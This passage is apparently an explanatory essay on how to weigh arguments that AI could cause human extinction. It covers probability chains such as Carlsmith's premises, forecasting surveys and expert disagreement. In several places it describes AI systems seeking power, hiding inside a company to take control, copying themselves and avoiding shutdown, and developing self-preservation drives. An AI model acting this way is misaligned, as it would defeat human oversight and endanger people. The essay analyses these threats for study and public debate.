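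OpenAI described the same difficulty on the same day. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the company makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards, and that the September pause had a "real competitive cost". OpenAI also said that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control. It wants the industry to adopt shared standards, including limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence.

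Amodei wants a law that would make companies wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and would let the authorities block training that doesn't meet safety standards. Such a law would supply the missing authority and put competitors under the same limits, at least within one country. But he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, but barely argues for it.

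Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, so he concludes an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States was serious, and resume slowly if negotiations failed.

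Lifland and Amodei both think people can still choose, and their disagreement depends largely on how much time the extra safety work would take. If a few months were enough, a company with a comfortable lead could wait alone and stay ahead. If it took ten years, even a government willing to wait would have to persuade its rivals to wait too.

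## Turning several uncertain steps into one probability

Someone who has judged the four links one at a time can combine them by multiplying, provided that each probability assumes the earlier links hold. For three claims, the rule is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Carlsmith applied this rule to his six premises in 2021:

| Carlsmith's premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
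|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power, with very large effects | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
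| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He therefore put the chance that all six premises are true at about 5%, and later raised it to above 10%. Modest changes to the premises' probabilities would be enough to produce that increase. Raising each of the first five by 15% of its value, so that 40% becomes 46% and 65% becomes about 75%, brings the overall probability to 10.3%. Lowering them by the same proportion brings it to 2.3%.

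A chain of five steps has a 59% chance of holding if each step has a 90% chance, but only a 33% chance if each has an 80% chance. In this example, the difference between 80% and 90% determines whether people should call the conclusion likely. Yet few people can tell which of the two better describes their confidence in a forecast about technology that nobody has built, and their answers can depend even on whether they type a number or press a button.

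### A vivid story and a long chain

A chain of steps can't be more probable than its least probable step, but people often judge as if it could. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. Most of the people they asked thought she was more likely to be a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. She can't be, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the *conjunction fallacy*.

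Professional forecasters have also judged two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. Tversky and Kahneman asked some forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in the following year. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would break off. The second group gave higher estimates, probably because the invasion supplied a reason for the break.

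Scenarios about AI can have the same effect. Readers of Ajeya Cotra's takeover scenario, in which agents hide inside an AI company and gradually come to control it, may rate that scenario as more likely than they rated a takeover of any kind before reading it. They may be right to raise their probability of a takeover if they hadn't thought of this scenario before. But they can't consistently think that this scenario is more likely than a takeover overall.

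Eliezer Yudkowsky warns of an error in the opposite direction, the *multiple-stage fallacy*, in which someone divides an event into many stages, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies them into a tiny number. His example is a 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages. Six stages at 50% each give a probability of less than 2%, but Trump won the nomination.

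Yudkowsky blames three habits for making the combined probability too low. When people estimate the probability of a stage, they don't properly assume that the earlier stages have happened, and they avoid very high probabilities. They also forget that an event can happen without all the listed stages.

The failure to assume the earlier stages is the hardest of these to avoid. Imagine a reader who can't decide between two pictures of the world, and gives each a 50% chance. In one, institutions are robust, and each of four steps towards disaster has a 30% chance. In the other they are fragile, and each step has a 90% chance. Asked about any step on its own, she should say 60%. Multiplying four of those gives 13%, but the correct answer is much higher:

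P(all four steps) = 0.5 × 0.3⁴ + 0.5 × 0.9⁴ = 33%

Each step that happens is evidence that she lives in the fragile world, so her probability for the next step should rise from 60% to 75%, then 84%, then 88%. As Carlsmith warned, people find it hard to update this way when they are only imagining that the earlier steps happened.

Yudkowsky's other example was a blog post by Jeff Kaufman about cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replies that he did estimate each step assuming the earlier ones had gone well. He also saw only one main route to revival, and he had no motive to list extra obstacles, since he wanted cryonics to work and would have signed up if the probability had been high enough. He concedes that imagining the earlier steps is hard, and that this is a reason to take such predictions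 less seriously.

Kaufman also defends the method in general. People who run websites often estimate how many visitors will become customers by estimating each step along the way, and he says this works much better than guessing the overall rate. The comparison supports his case only slightly, because nobody can measure the probabilities of Carlsmith's steps the way a business can measure how many visitors complete each of its steps. The evidence against the method is also weak. Of Yudkowsky's two examples, only Silver's forecast has a known outcome, and one bad forecast doesn't show that multiplying the probabilities of several steps usually gives an answer that is too low.

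### The same dispute about AI

A philosophy blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog used a chain in his review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He listed five ways in which humanity might escape a takeover by misaligned AI, each on the assumption that the ones before it had failed:

- nobody ever builds superintelligent agents (10%);
- ordinary training is enough to prevent catastrophic misalignment (70%);
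- more sophisticated methods prevent it instead (70%);
- an AI has a near miss, and people shut it down (60%);
- the AI turns out to be unable to defeat humanity (20%).

Multiplying the chances that each of these fails gives:

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 2.6%

The blogger knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and thought he had avoided it, because at each stage he had assumed that the earlier ways of avoiding catastrophe had failed. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that stating this assumption isn't enough. If ordinary training had failed, for example, that would suggest that alignment is harder than the blogger now thinks, so more sophisticated methods would also be less likely to work. Lowering those methods' chance of success from 70% to 40%, and the chance of a successful shutdown from 60% to 40%, would triple his final probability to 7.8%.

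Harms also complains that the chain leaves out some routes. People might use an obedient AI to commit an atrocity, or lose their power so gradually that there is never a near miss. The blogger did give misuse a separate probability of 8%. Adding that to his 2.6% for the chain makes roughly 10%, so most of his total comes from outside the chain.

To show how easily a chain of steps misleads, Harms builds one that favours his own side. To survive superintelligence for a century, humanity has to survive every one of the hundred years. Someone who knows little about any particular year might think 99% sounds reasonable for each, but multiplying those probabilities gives only a 37% chance of surviving the century. Splitting either outcome, survival or doom, into steps makes that outcome look unlikely.

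Supporters make a similar mistake when they argue that there are many routes to catastrophe. If the routes can't happen together, their probabilities add up, so twenty routes with a 0.1% chance each give a total of 2%. But a reader who gives anything she can imagine at least a 1% chance will get a total of at least 20%. Supporters seldom add up the probabilities. They usually just say that a great deal could go wrong, which suggests a large total without giving readers any estimates to check.

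Many people probably don't multiply or add probabilities at all. *Slippery-slope arguments* warn that one step will lead to others until something bad happens. In experiments published in 2011, Adam Corner, Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford found that people were more convinced by these arguments when the beginning and end of the slope seemed to belong to the same category. The experiments weren't about AI, but a reader might similarly think of an AI that cheats in a test and an AI that kills people as examples of "AI misbehaving", and accept that one would lead to the other without asking how probable the steps between them are.

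### How superforecasters rated Carlsmith's premises

A single overall probability doesn't show which step people disagree about. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked a group of superforecasters to review Carlsmith's report and give a probability for each premise. Some had expertise in AI. The forecasters first worked alone, then discussed their views on a shared platform, and made their final updates in May 2023. Carlsmith's employer, Open Philanthropy, paid for the project.

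| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters' median, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Difficulty of building safe systems | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Power-seeking with very large effects | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 1% |

Multiplied together, the superforecasters' probabilities for the first three premises come to 42%, compared with 21% for Carlsmith's. Their probabilities for the last three come to 0.5%, compared with 25% for his. Trying to persuade these forecasters that safe AI is hard to build would therefore be a waste of time, since they already think it is harder than he does.

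They differed most over the fifth premise, that AI systems that had already done enormous damage would go on to defeat everyone who tried to stop them. Replacing his 40% with their 5%, and changing nothing else, cuts his total from 5.1% to 0.6%.

The disagreement over the sixth premise, that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, is of a different kind. Carlsmith thinks this question belongs more to ethics than to forecasting, and a record of accurate forecasts does not especially qualify someone to answer it. The premise also matters less to the result, since replacing the superforecasters' 40% with Carlsmith's 95% would raise the product of their estimates only from 0.2% to 0.5%.

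That product of 0.2% is a fifth of the 1% they gave for all six premises together. The gap could arise because multiplying the medians for each premise doesn't necessarily give the median of the forecasters' individual products. Suppose three forecasters judge two premises. One says 80% and 10%, another says 10% and 80%, and the last says 10% and 10%. The median for each premise is 10%, and those medians multiply to 1%. But the forecasters' individual products are 8%, 8% and 1%, with a median of 8%. Yudkowsky might instead attribute the gap to the multiple-stage fallacy.

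Good Judgment also asked the superforecasters about the danger without using the six premises. They gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if that happened, a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Together these imply a risk of at least 2.4%. Some of the difference from 1% comes from the later date, and some may come from the superforecasters being free to count routes that Carlsmith's premises leave out.

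Carlsmith says that these results, along with others, made him somewhat more sceptical of his own view, but that the written reviews didn't change his mind much. He is also unsure how much to defer to forecasters on such long-range questions.

### Asking how humanity would survive

Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne turn the question round. Instead of asking how AI would destroy humanity, they ask how humanity would survive, and describe four "survival stories":

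- *Technical plateau:* science never produces extremely powerful AI.
- *Cultural plateau:* humanity bans the research that would produce it.
- *Alignment:* extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- *Oversight:* people reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so the probability of destruction is the product of the four chances of failure, each on the assumption that the earlier stories have failed. Cappelen and his co-authors work this out for several imaginary people:

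| Person | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| "Alignment fan" | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

These totals aren't comparable with Carlsmith's. Cappelen and his co-authors look a few thousand years ahead, and they count near-extinction and a loss of human autonomy as destruction.

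Asking sceptics for "survival stories", or explanations of how humanity will survive, is supposed to put the burden of proof on them, but it adds no evidence. In each story, a step in the argument for doom fails, so someone who gives a 90% chance that humanity fails to ban dangerous research already gives a 10% chance that it succeeds. She should reach the same overall probability of doom whether she is asked about the steps or the stories.

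A sceptic also doesn't need to pick one survival story, and it would be unfair to demand that she do so. The moderate optimist thinks each of the four stories is as likely to fail as to succeed, yet is about 94% confident that humanity will survive. In the same way, someone with four spare keys can be confident of getting into the house without knowing which key she will find.

The approach is more useful for testing extreme confidence. Someone who puts the risk at one in ten thousand has to give each story about a 90% chance of coming true, even after assuming that the earlier ones have failed. Cappelen and his co-authors also consider a reader who thinks there is an 80% chance that one kind of plateau or the other will occur. To keep the risk below 5%, she has to be more than 75% confident that alignment or oversight would save humanity if there were no plateau. They think such confidence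 is hard to justify given the difficulties each story faces, and conclude that the risk is at least 5%.

That conclusion depends partly on the list, since adding a fifth story with a 50% chance would halve every figure in the last column. The paper mentions a few candidates, such as a lasting stalemate between hostile AIs, but treats them as special cases of alignment or oversight. A cautious reader who gives middling answers will therefore get a lower risk estimate from a longer list, just as she would from a longer version of Carlsmith's argument.

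The argument depends even more on the long timescale. Cappelen and his co-authors argue that oversight would have to be nearly perfect because small risks build up over thousands of years. A risk of 0.1% a year adds up to 63% over a thousand years if it stays constant, but to about 18% if it halves every century. They consider whether AI could help make AI safer, but reply that safety will sometimes fall behind when systems gain new abilities, and that enough such periods would eventually be fatal. They may be right, but this is a forecast about how fast safety will improve relative to capabilities, so the burden of proof here is theirs.

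### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested whether a long discussion would bring supporters and critics closer together, as it should if they disagreed only because they hadn't heard each other's reasons. They used an *adversarial collaboration*, a study in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. They reported it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* and published it in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

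The study had 22 participants. The eleven "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had earlier put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. The participants debated on a private forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each of them had a call with someone from the other group, in which the two had to summarise each other's views. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

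Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100:

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The discussion explains little of even this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said that governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously, a shift that was happening outside the project. The sceptics' median estimate rose slightly, while their mean fell.

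"Existential catastrophe" also had a narrow meaning here, covering only extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people or almost no economy. It excluded a world in which people lived comfortably under AI rule forever. The groups were also far apart on whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 (1% against 32%), so the definition doesn't explain their disagreement.

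Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that misunderstanding was the cause, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. They chose participants who strongly disagreed, so the study can't show how an undecided person would respond to the same eight weeks. Opponents in other fields don't always change each other's minds either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave more complicated answers.

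### What would change their minds

The participants also looked for *cruxes*, meaning questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas. A crux has to be uncertain as well as important, because an answer that everyone already expects won't move anybody. Rosenberg and colleagues give two illustrations of a moderately good crux, each with a 20% chance of happening:

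| Reader | Estimate now | If it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 6.2% | 29.7% |
| Sceptic | 1% | 3.4% | 0.4% |

In each row, the two possible later estimates average out to the present one when weighted by 20% and 80%, as consistency requires.

One of the best real cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown without human help. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Questions about AI's economic effects, which take up much of the public debate, were expected to narrow it less.

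The most useful questions differed between the groups. Sceptics mostly wanted to know about lethal technologies and real cases of AI systems seeking power, while the concerned participants wanted to know whether alignment research was succeeding. A campaigner who answers the question that troubles her most may therefore not resolve her opponent's main doubt.

Sceptics said that demonstrations would sway them where theory hadn't. The attack on Hugging Face in 2026 demonstrated part of what the METR question describes, but it didn't show that the agents could survive on their own and resist shutdown. It would be worth asking the same 22 people for their estimates again.

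The groups agreed on some things. Both thought it very likely that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 (90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned). The sceptics gave a 30% chance of something terrible happening within a thousand years, and the concerned 40%, counting outcomes such as the loss of half the population or widespread misery. But much of their disagreement about this century was about how fast change would come. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace people as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

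Rosenberg and colleagues list four main reasons for the remaining gap. The groups disagreed about when AI will far exceed human abilities, how often it will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. These correspond closely to capability, goals, opportunity and control, so the groups disagreed about every step in the argument.

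The concerned participants also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas the sceptics doubted that such arguments help much in predicting the future. Multiplying probabilities explains some of this doubt, since every step is another chance to be wrong. But a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the concerned group described survival as the outcome that requires many things to go right, some of which seem unlikely. On that view, the sceptics are relying on a long chain of steps.

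A person can describe either extinction or survival as the outcome that requires several uncertain steps, so neither description settles how likely extinction is. Which one seems right depends on what the person considers the normal course of events, and people get much of their sense of what is normal from the past.

### Base rates and failed prophecies

A *base rate* is how often something happens in cases of a given kind. Forecasters usually start with one and then adjust it for whatever is special about the particular case. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration relied on the observation that the world usually changes slowly. Another commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary wrote that no technology has ever wiped out humanity, and that no machine has ever had the abilities or the independent supply chain that the argument requires. The commenter said that anyone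 who predicts a break with this record has to explain why the future will be different.

People have also predicted doom many times. In 1844 thousands of Americans waited for Christ to return on a date that followers of the preacher William Miller had calculated. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines did occur, but they killed far fewer people. Readers who know this history have a reason to discount the next warning before they hear its details.

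The history of failed extinction predictions is weaker evidence than it looks, because a correct prediction would leave nobody to record it. Anyone looking back will find that every such prediction failed, whether extinction is very rare or fairly common. Predictions of disasters that leave survivors, such as Ehrlich's, don't have this problem, so their failures are real evidence that people who warn of catastrophe often overestimate its speed and underestimate how well others will adapt.

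Supporters reply that no past case is comparable, because nobody has ever built anything more intelligent than people. The concerned participants preferred to compare AI with the arrival of humans on new continents, which was often followed by the extinction of large mammals. They could be accused of picking a convenient set of cases, but so could a critic who compares AI with the printing press. There is no neutral way to decide which set AI belongs to, and the choice can move the base rate from almost zero to an alarming level.

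The claim that nothing like this has happened before also doesn't show that the risk is high, since Miller's followers could have said the same. If there really are no comparable cases, the past supports neither a high probability nor a low one, and supporters of the argument have to rely on its steps.

Strong enough evidence can also outweigh a low base rate. Suppose a reader starts with a probability of one in a thousand because of humanity's long record of survival, then finds evidence she thinks is twenty times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. Her probability should rise to about 2%. To reach 50%, she would need evidence about a thousand times as likely if the danger is real. She can use this method to work out how strong the evidence about AI would have to be to justify a given probability, but she has to judge its actual strength separately.

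### Reporting the evidence for and against separately

A probability of 10% could mean that someone has studied a danger closely and found it small, or that they know almost nothing about it. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) argues that a single number doesn't show which is true. Lohn, who works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes keeping the evidence for a catastrophe separate from the evidence against it.

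He explains it with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank, but not the other three. Three reasonable questions then have different answers:

| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How strong is the evidence that a star will come up? (*Belief*) | 1/6 | One side certainly has a star |
| How far is a star still possible? (*Plausibility*) | 4/6 | Only two sides certainly have none |
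| How probable is a star? | 1/3 | One of the three known sides has a star |

The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures how much you don't know. If you could see every side of the die, all three answers would be the same.

For AI, Lohn would have each expert divide 100% between certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. A government would want to know whether an expert who says 25% means 25% for, 75% against and no ignorance, which is a confident judgement, or 0.1% for, 0.3% against and 99.6% ignorance, which is close to admitting she doesn't know. The second split still implies 25% because the evidence for a catastrophe is a quarter of what little evidence there is.

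The distinction might explain some of the gap between the two groups in the adversarial collaboration, whose first estimates differed by a factor of 250. Lohn points out that both groups could have had the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.05%, if the sceptics thought there was strong evidence against it and the concerned thought there was hardly any. Their disagreement would then have been about the evidence against catastrophe. Nobody asked them, so this is only a possibility, and the reasons they gave suggest that they also disagreed about the evidence for it.

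He proposes that officials keep asking experts for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is that something will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. A non-specialist can ask the same two questions about each of the four links.

The answers can be humbling. Say she thinks that the evidence for each link deserves 30%, the evidence against it 20%, and her ignorance the remaining 50%, in each case assuming that the earlier links hold. Multiplying in the same way as before gives:

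Belief in all four links = 0.3⁴ = 0.8%

Plausibility of all four links = 0.8⁴ = 41%

If she had been asked only for probabilities, Lohn's conversion would have given 60% for each link and 13% for the chain, and neither figure would have shown how little she knew.

The method has its own problems. It is hard to say what "30% of the evidence" means, and Lohn admits that these numbers, like probabilities, are attempts to quantify the unknowable. Combining several experts' estimates is even harder. In one of his examples, two experts assign 15% and 20% to catastrophe and the rest to no catastrophe. One standard rule gives a combined Plausibility of about 4%, and another gives 32%. Both rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence, which is rarely true of people who read the same papers about AI, so he describes a third method for experts who share sources.

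A wide range is also hard to act on. Plausibility will be high for almost any danger that nobody understands, including some that deserve no attention. If someone offered you a bet on the die that paid $6 for a star, deciding whether to pay $1, $2 or $4 for it would amount to choosing a probability. Governments are in the same position when they decide how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe.

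## Whom to believe when one cannot check the argument

Someone without training in AI can check whether the argument's conclusion follows from its premises. She can't easily check a claim about how training shapes a model's goals, so at some point she has to take somebody's word for it, and the people who know most about the subject contradict one another. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts* (2001), asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two such people. He lists five kinds of evidence:

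| Kind of evidence | What a non-specialist finds in the dispute about AI and extinction |
|---|---|
| The experts' arguments, and how well they answer each other | Long public debates in which both sides have replies |
| Agreement from other experts | Wide disagreement |
| Other experts' assessments of them, including qualifications | Prizes and senior posts on both sides |
| Interests and biases | Plenty on both sides |
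| Past record | None on extinction, and a short one on AI progress |

Goldman thinks experts' past records may be the best evidence non-specialists have about whom to believe, because a claim that only an expert can assess today may be one that anybody can check later. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can see whether it happens. Nobody can check forecasts of extinction this way. If humanity dies out, nobody will be alive to check them, and if it survives the century, that will be consistent with a forecast of 0.1% and with one of 30%.

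A novice can also learn something by watching experts argue, even when she can't follow every point. If one expert rebuts each of the other's claims and gets no rebuttals back, that expert probably knows more. Goldman warns that a quick, smooth answer may only reflect practice at debating. In the dispute over AI extinction risk, this test rarely produces a winner. In the eight-week adversarial collaboration, for example, each group could summarise the other's case well.

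### When numbers count

A second expert's agreement is further evidence for a claim only if that expert is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. Goldman's counterexample to siding with the larger group of experts is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers add no evidence beyond the guru's word, because they would agree with him whether he was right or wrong.

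Suppose a reader gives the danger a 5% probability and thinks any expert is twice as likely to warn of it if it is real as if it isn't. One warning should raise her probability to about 9.5%. Three warnings from experts who reached their views independently should raise it to about 30%. But if the second and third experts simply trust the first, she should stay at about 9.5%. Most real groups of experts fall between these two cases. Many of the people who warn of extinction have read the same books and worked at the same few companies, and sceptics borrow objections from one another too.

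*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 models from 33 developers to a survey question about human extinction or a similar disempowerment. The median estimate was 10%, and the middle 90% of estimates lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than among human experts. Developers train their models on much the same human writing, including articles about what experts think, so this agreement is weak evidence about the risk, and asking a second chatbot is a poor way to check the first.

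### Anderson's criteria

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson is more hopeful than Goldman. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), she argues that citizens don't have to assess technical reasoning themselves if they can reliably judge what trustworthy experts agree on. On climate change, she says, this is easy for anyone with an ordinary education and access to the web. She has four criteria:

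- *Expertise.* Active researchers in the relevant field rank above scientists in other fields, and the field's leaders rank highest.
- *Honesty.* Conflicts of interest, plagiarism and a habit of misrepresenting opponents count against an expert.
- *Epistemic responsibility.* A responsible expert shares data, submits work to peer review and answers objections.
- *Consensus.* The great majority of the experts who pass the other tests should agree.

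The first criterion doesn't separate the two sides. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing. Hinton and Bengio warn of extinction, while LeCun thinks the danger is overstated. It is also unclear which field is relevant, since machine learning covers only part of the argument.

The criterion of responsibility is more useful, because a reader needs no technical knowledge to notice that someone has answered an objection by repeating the original claim. But it is better for identifying individuals worth ignoring than for finding out which side is right. Some of Anderson's other tests take more skill than she suggests, because people who have never done research will struggle to tell whether a survey's sample was fair or whether a scientist made up data.

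Anderson advises lay people to suspend judgement until the experts reach a consensus, but they haven't reached one on extinction from AI. Suspending judgement is different from deciding that the danger isn't real. Someone who has to vote on an AI law this year can't wait for the experts to agree, so she will be acting on some rough probability, even if she never states it.

### What AI experts know about the argument

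Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found two clusters of opinion. People with the "tool" view tended to think future AIs will have no goals of their own, the risks are overstated, and people can always turn off a misbehaving AI. People with the "agent" view expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought researchers should worry about catastrophe.

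| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% |
| People can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% |

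The clusters overlap. The first and third shares add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the respondents agreed with both statements. Those respondents may have been consistent, since a researcher could think that a 2% risk deserves serious work and that people who put it at 50% are exaggerating.

Many of these experts knew little of the literature on AI risk. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. (The survey's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of the term, but that is the share who claimed to know it well or fairly well.) Those who knew the literature tended to worry more. Among people familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism may come more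 from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

He may be right about some respondents, but the correlation could also arise because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about the danger, and people who read a little and find it unconvincing tend to stop. Similarly, someone who knows a lot about astrology is more likely than an astronomer to believe in it, but that is no reason for astronomers to study it. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the belief that the risks are overstated was also weak, at −0.23, so differences in one account for only about 5% of the differences in the other.

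People can also have an idea without knowing its name. At most 37% of the respondents knew even a little about instrumental convergence, but 51% expected self-preservation drives to emerge, so at least 14% accepted something close to the idea without knowing the term. Others who didn't know the term may have rejected the idea for good reasons. Whether people could always turn an AI off depends on where its copies are, who is watching it and who has the authority to act, not on an expert's vocabulary. But an expert who has never met the standard reply to her objection hasn't tested the objection against it, so her confidence deserves less weight.

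Field also gave each participant one of four passages to read. Three were warnings: a summary of worries about alignment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an older essay by Bill Joy mainly about other technologies, and a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Field sees this as a sign of firmly held worldviews. But only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 for each passage, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate effect.

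The sample has other limits. Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10% answered. The contrast between safety researchers and everyone else rests on at most about ten safety researchers, and most of them came from a fellowship programme in Cambridge that also funded the survey.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has run much larger surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Kestin and Soares later adapted one of the survey's questions, on the probability of human extinction or similar disempowerment, for their Harvard audience. They report that 1,321 researchers answered the original question, with a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

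AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median for the same general question had risen to 10%, with a mean of 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of the researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the commentator Richard Hanania says that a quarter gave 1% or less and concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

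The doubling of the median overstates how much opinion changed, since the mean rose by only about two points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small change of opinion near the middle can move the median straight from 5% to 10%. Both surveys took place well before the attack on Hugging Face and the other incidents of 2026, so they don't show how researchers reacted to these events.

Only about 10% of the 19,874 people invited in 2024 replied. The share of all invitees who would give extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance could be anywhere from about 4%, if none of those who didn't answer the question would, to about 96%, if all of them would. Both extremes are very unlikely, but the answers alone can't rule them out. Portfolio adds that the survey probably under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts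 drew its list. Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underestimate how robust the method is because of misunderstandings.

The effect of wording is harder to dismiss. The researchers gave even odds that by 2042 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Asked instead when every occupation could be automated, they gave 2098. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so it is hard to see why the second date should be 56 years later. If similar questions can produce such different dates, a single median for the chance of extinction deserves a wide margin of error.

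Other expert surveys can be mistaken for surveys about extinction. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 risks had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years under business as usual, but a financial loss of over $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced development. Someone could favour that policy because of concern about jobs or cyberattacks.

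### Named experts

Individual experts disagree even more than the medians suggest. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects these estimates, among others:

| Person | Estimated probability of "doom" |
|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Over 95% |
| Paul Christiano | 46% |
| Yoshua Bengio | 20% |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% |
| Yann LeCun | Under 0.01% |

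"Doom" means extinction for some of these people and a permanent loss of power for others, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. The figures also change as people pass them on. For LeCun, Field cites a post that gives his estimate as under 1%, a limit a hundred times higher than the one in the table.

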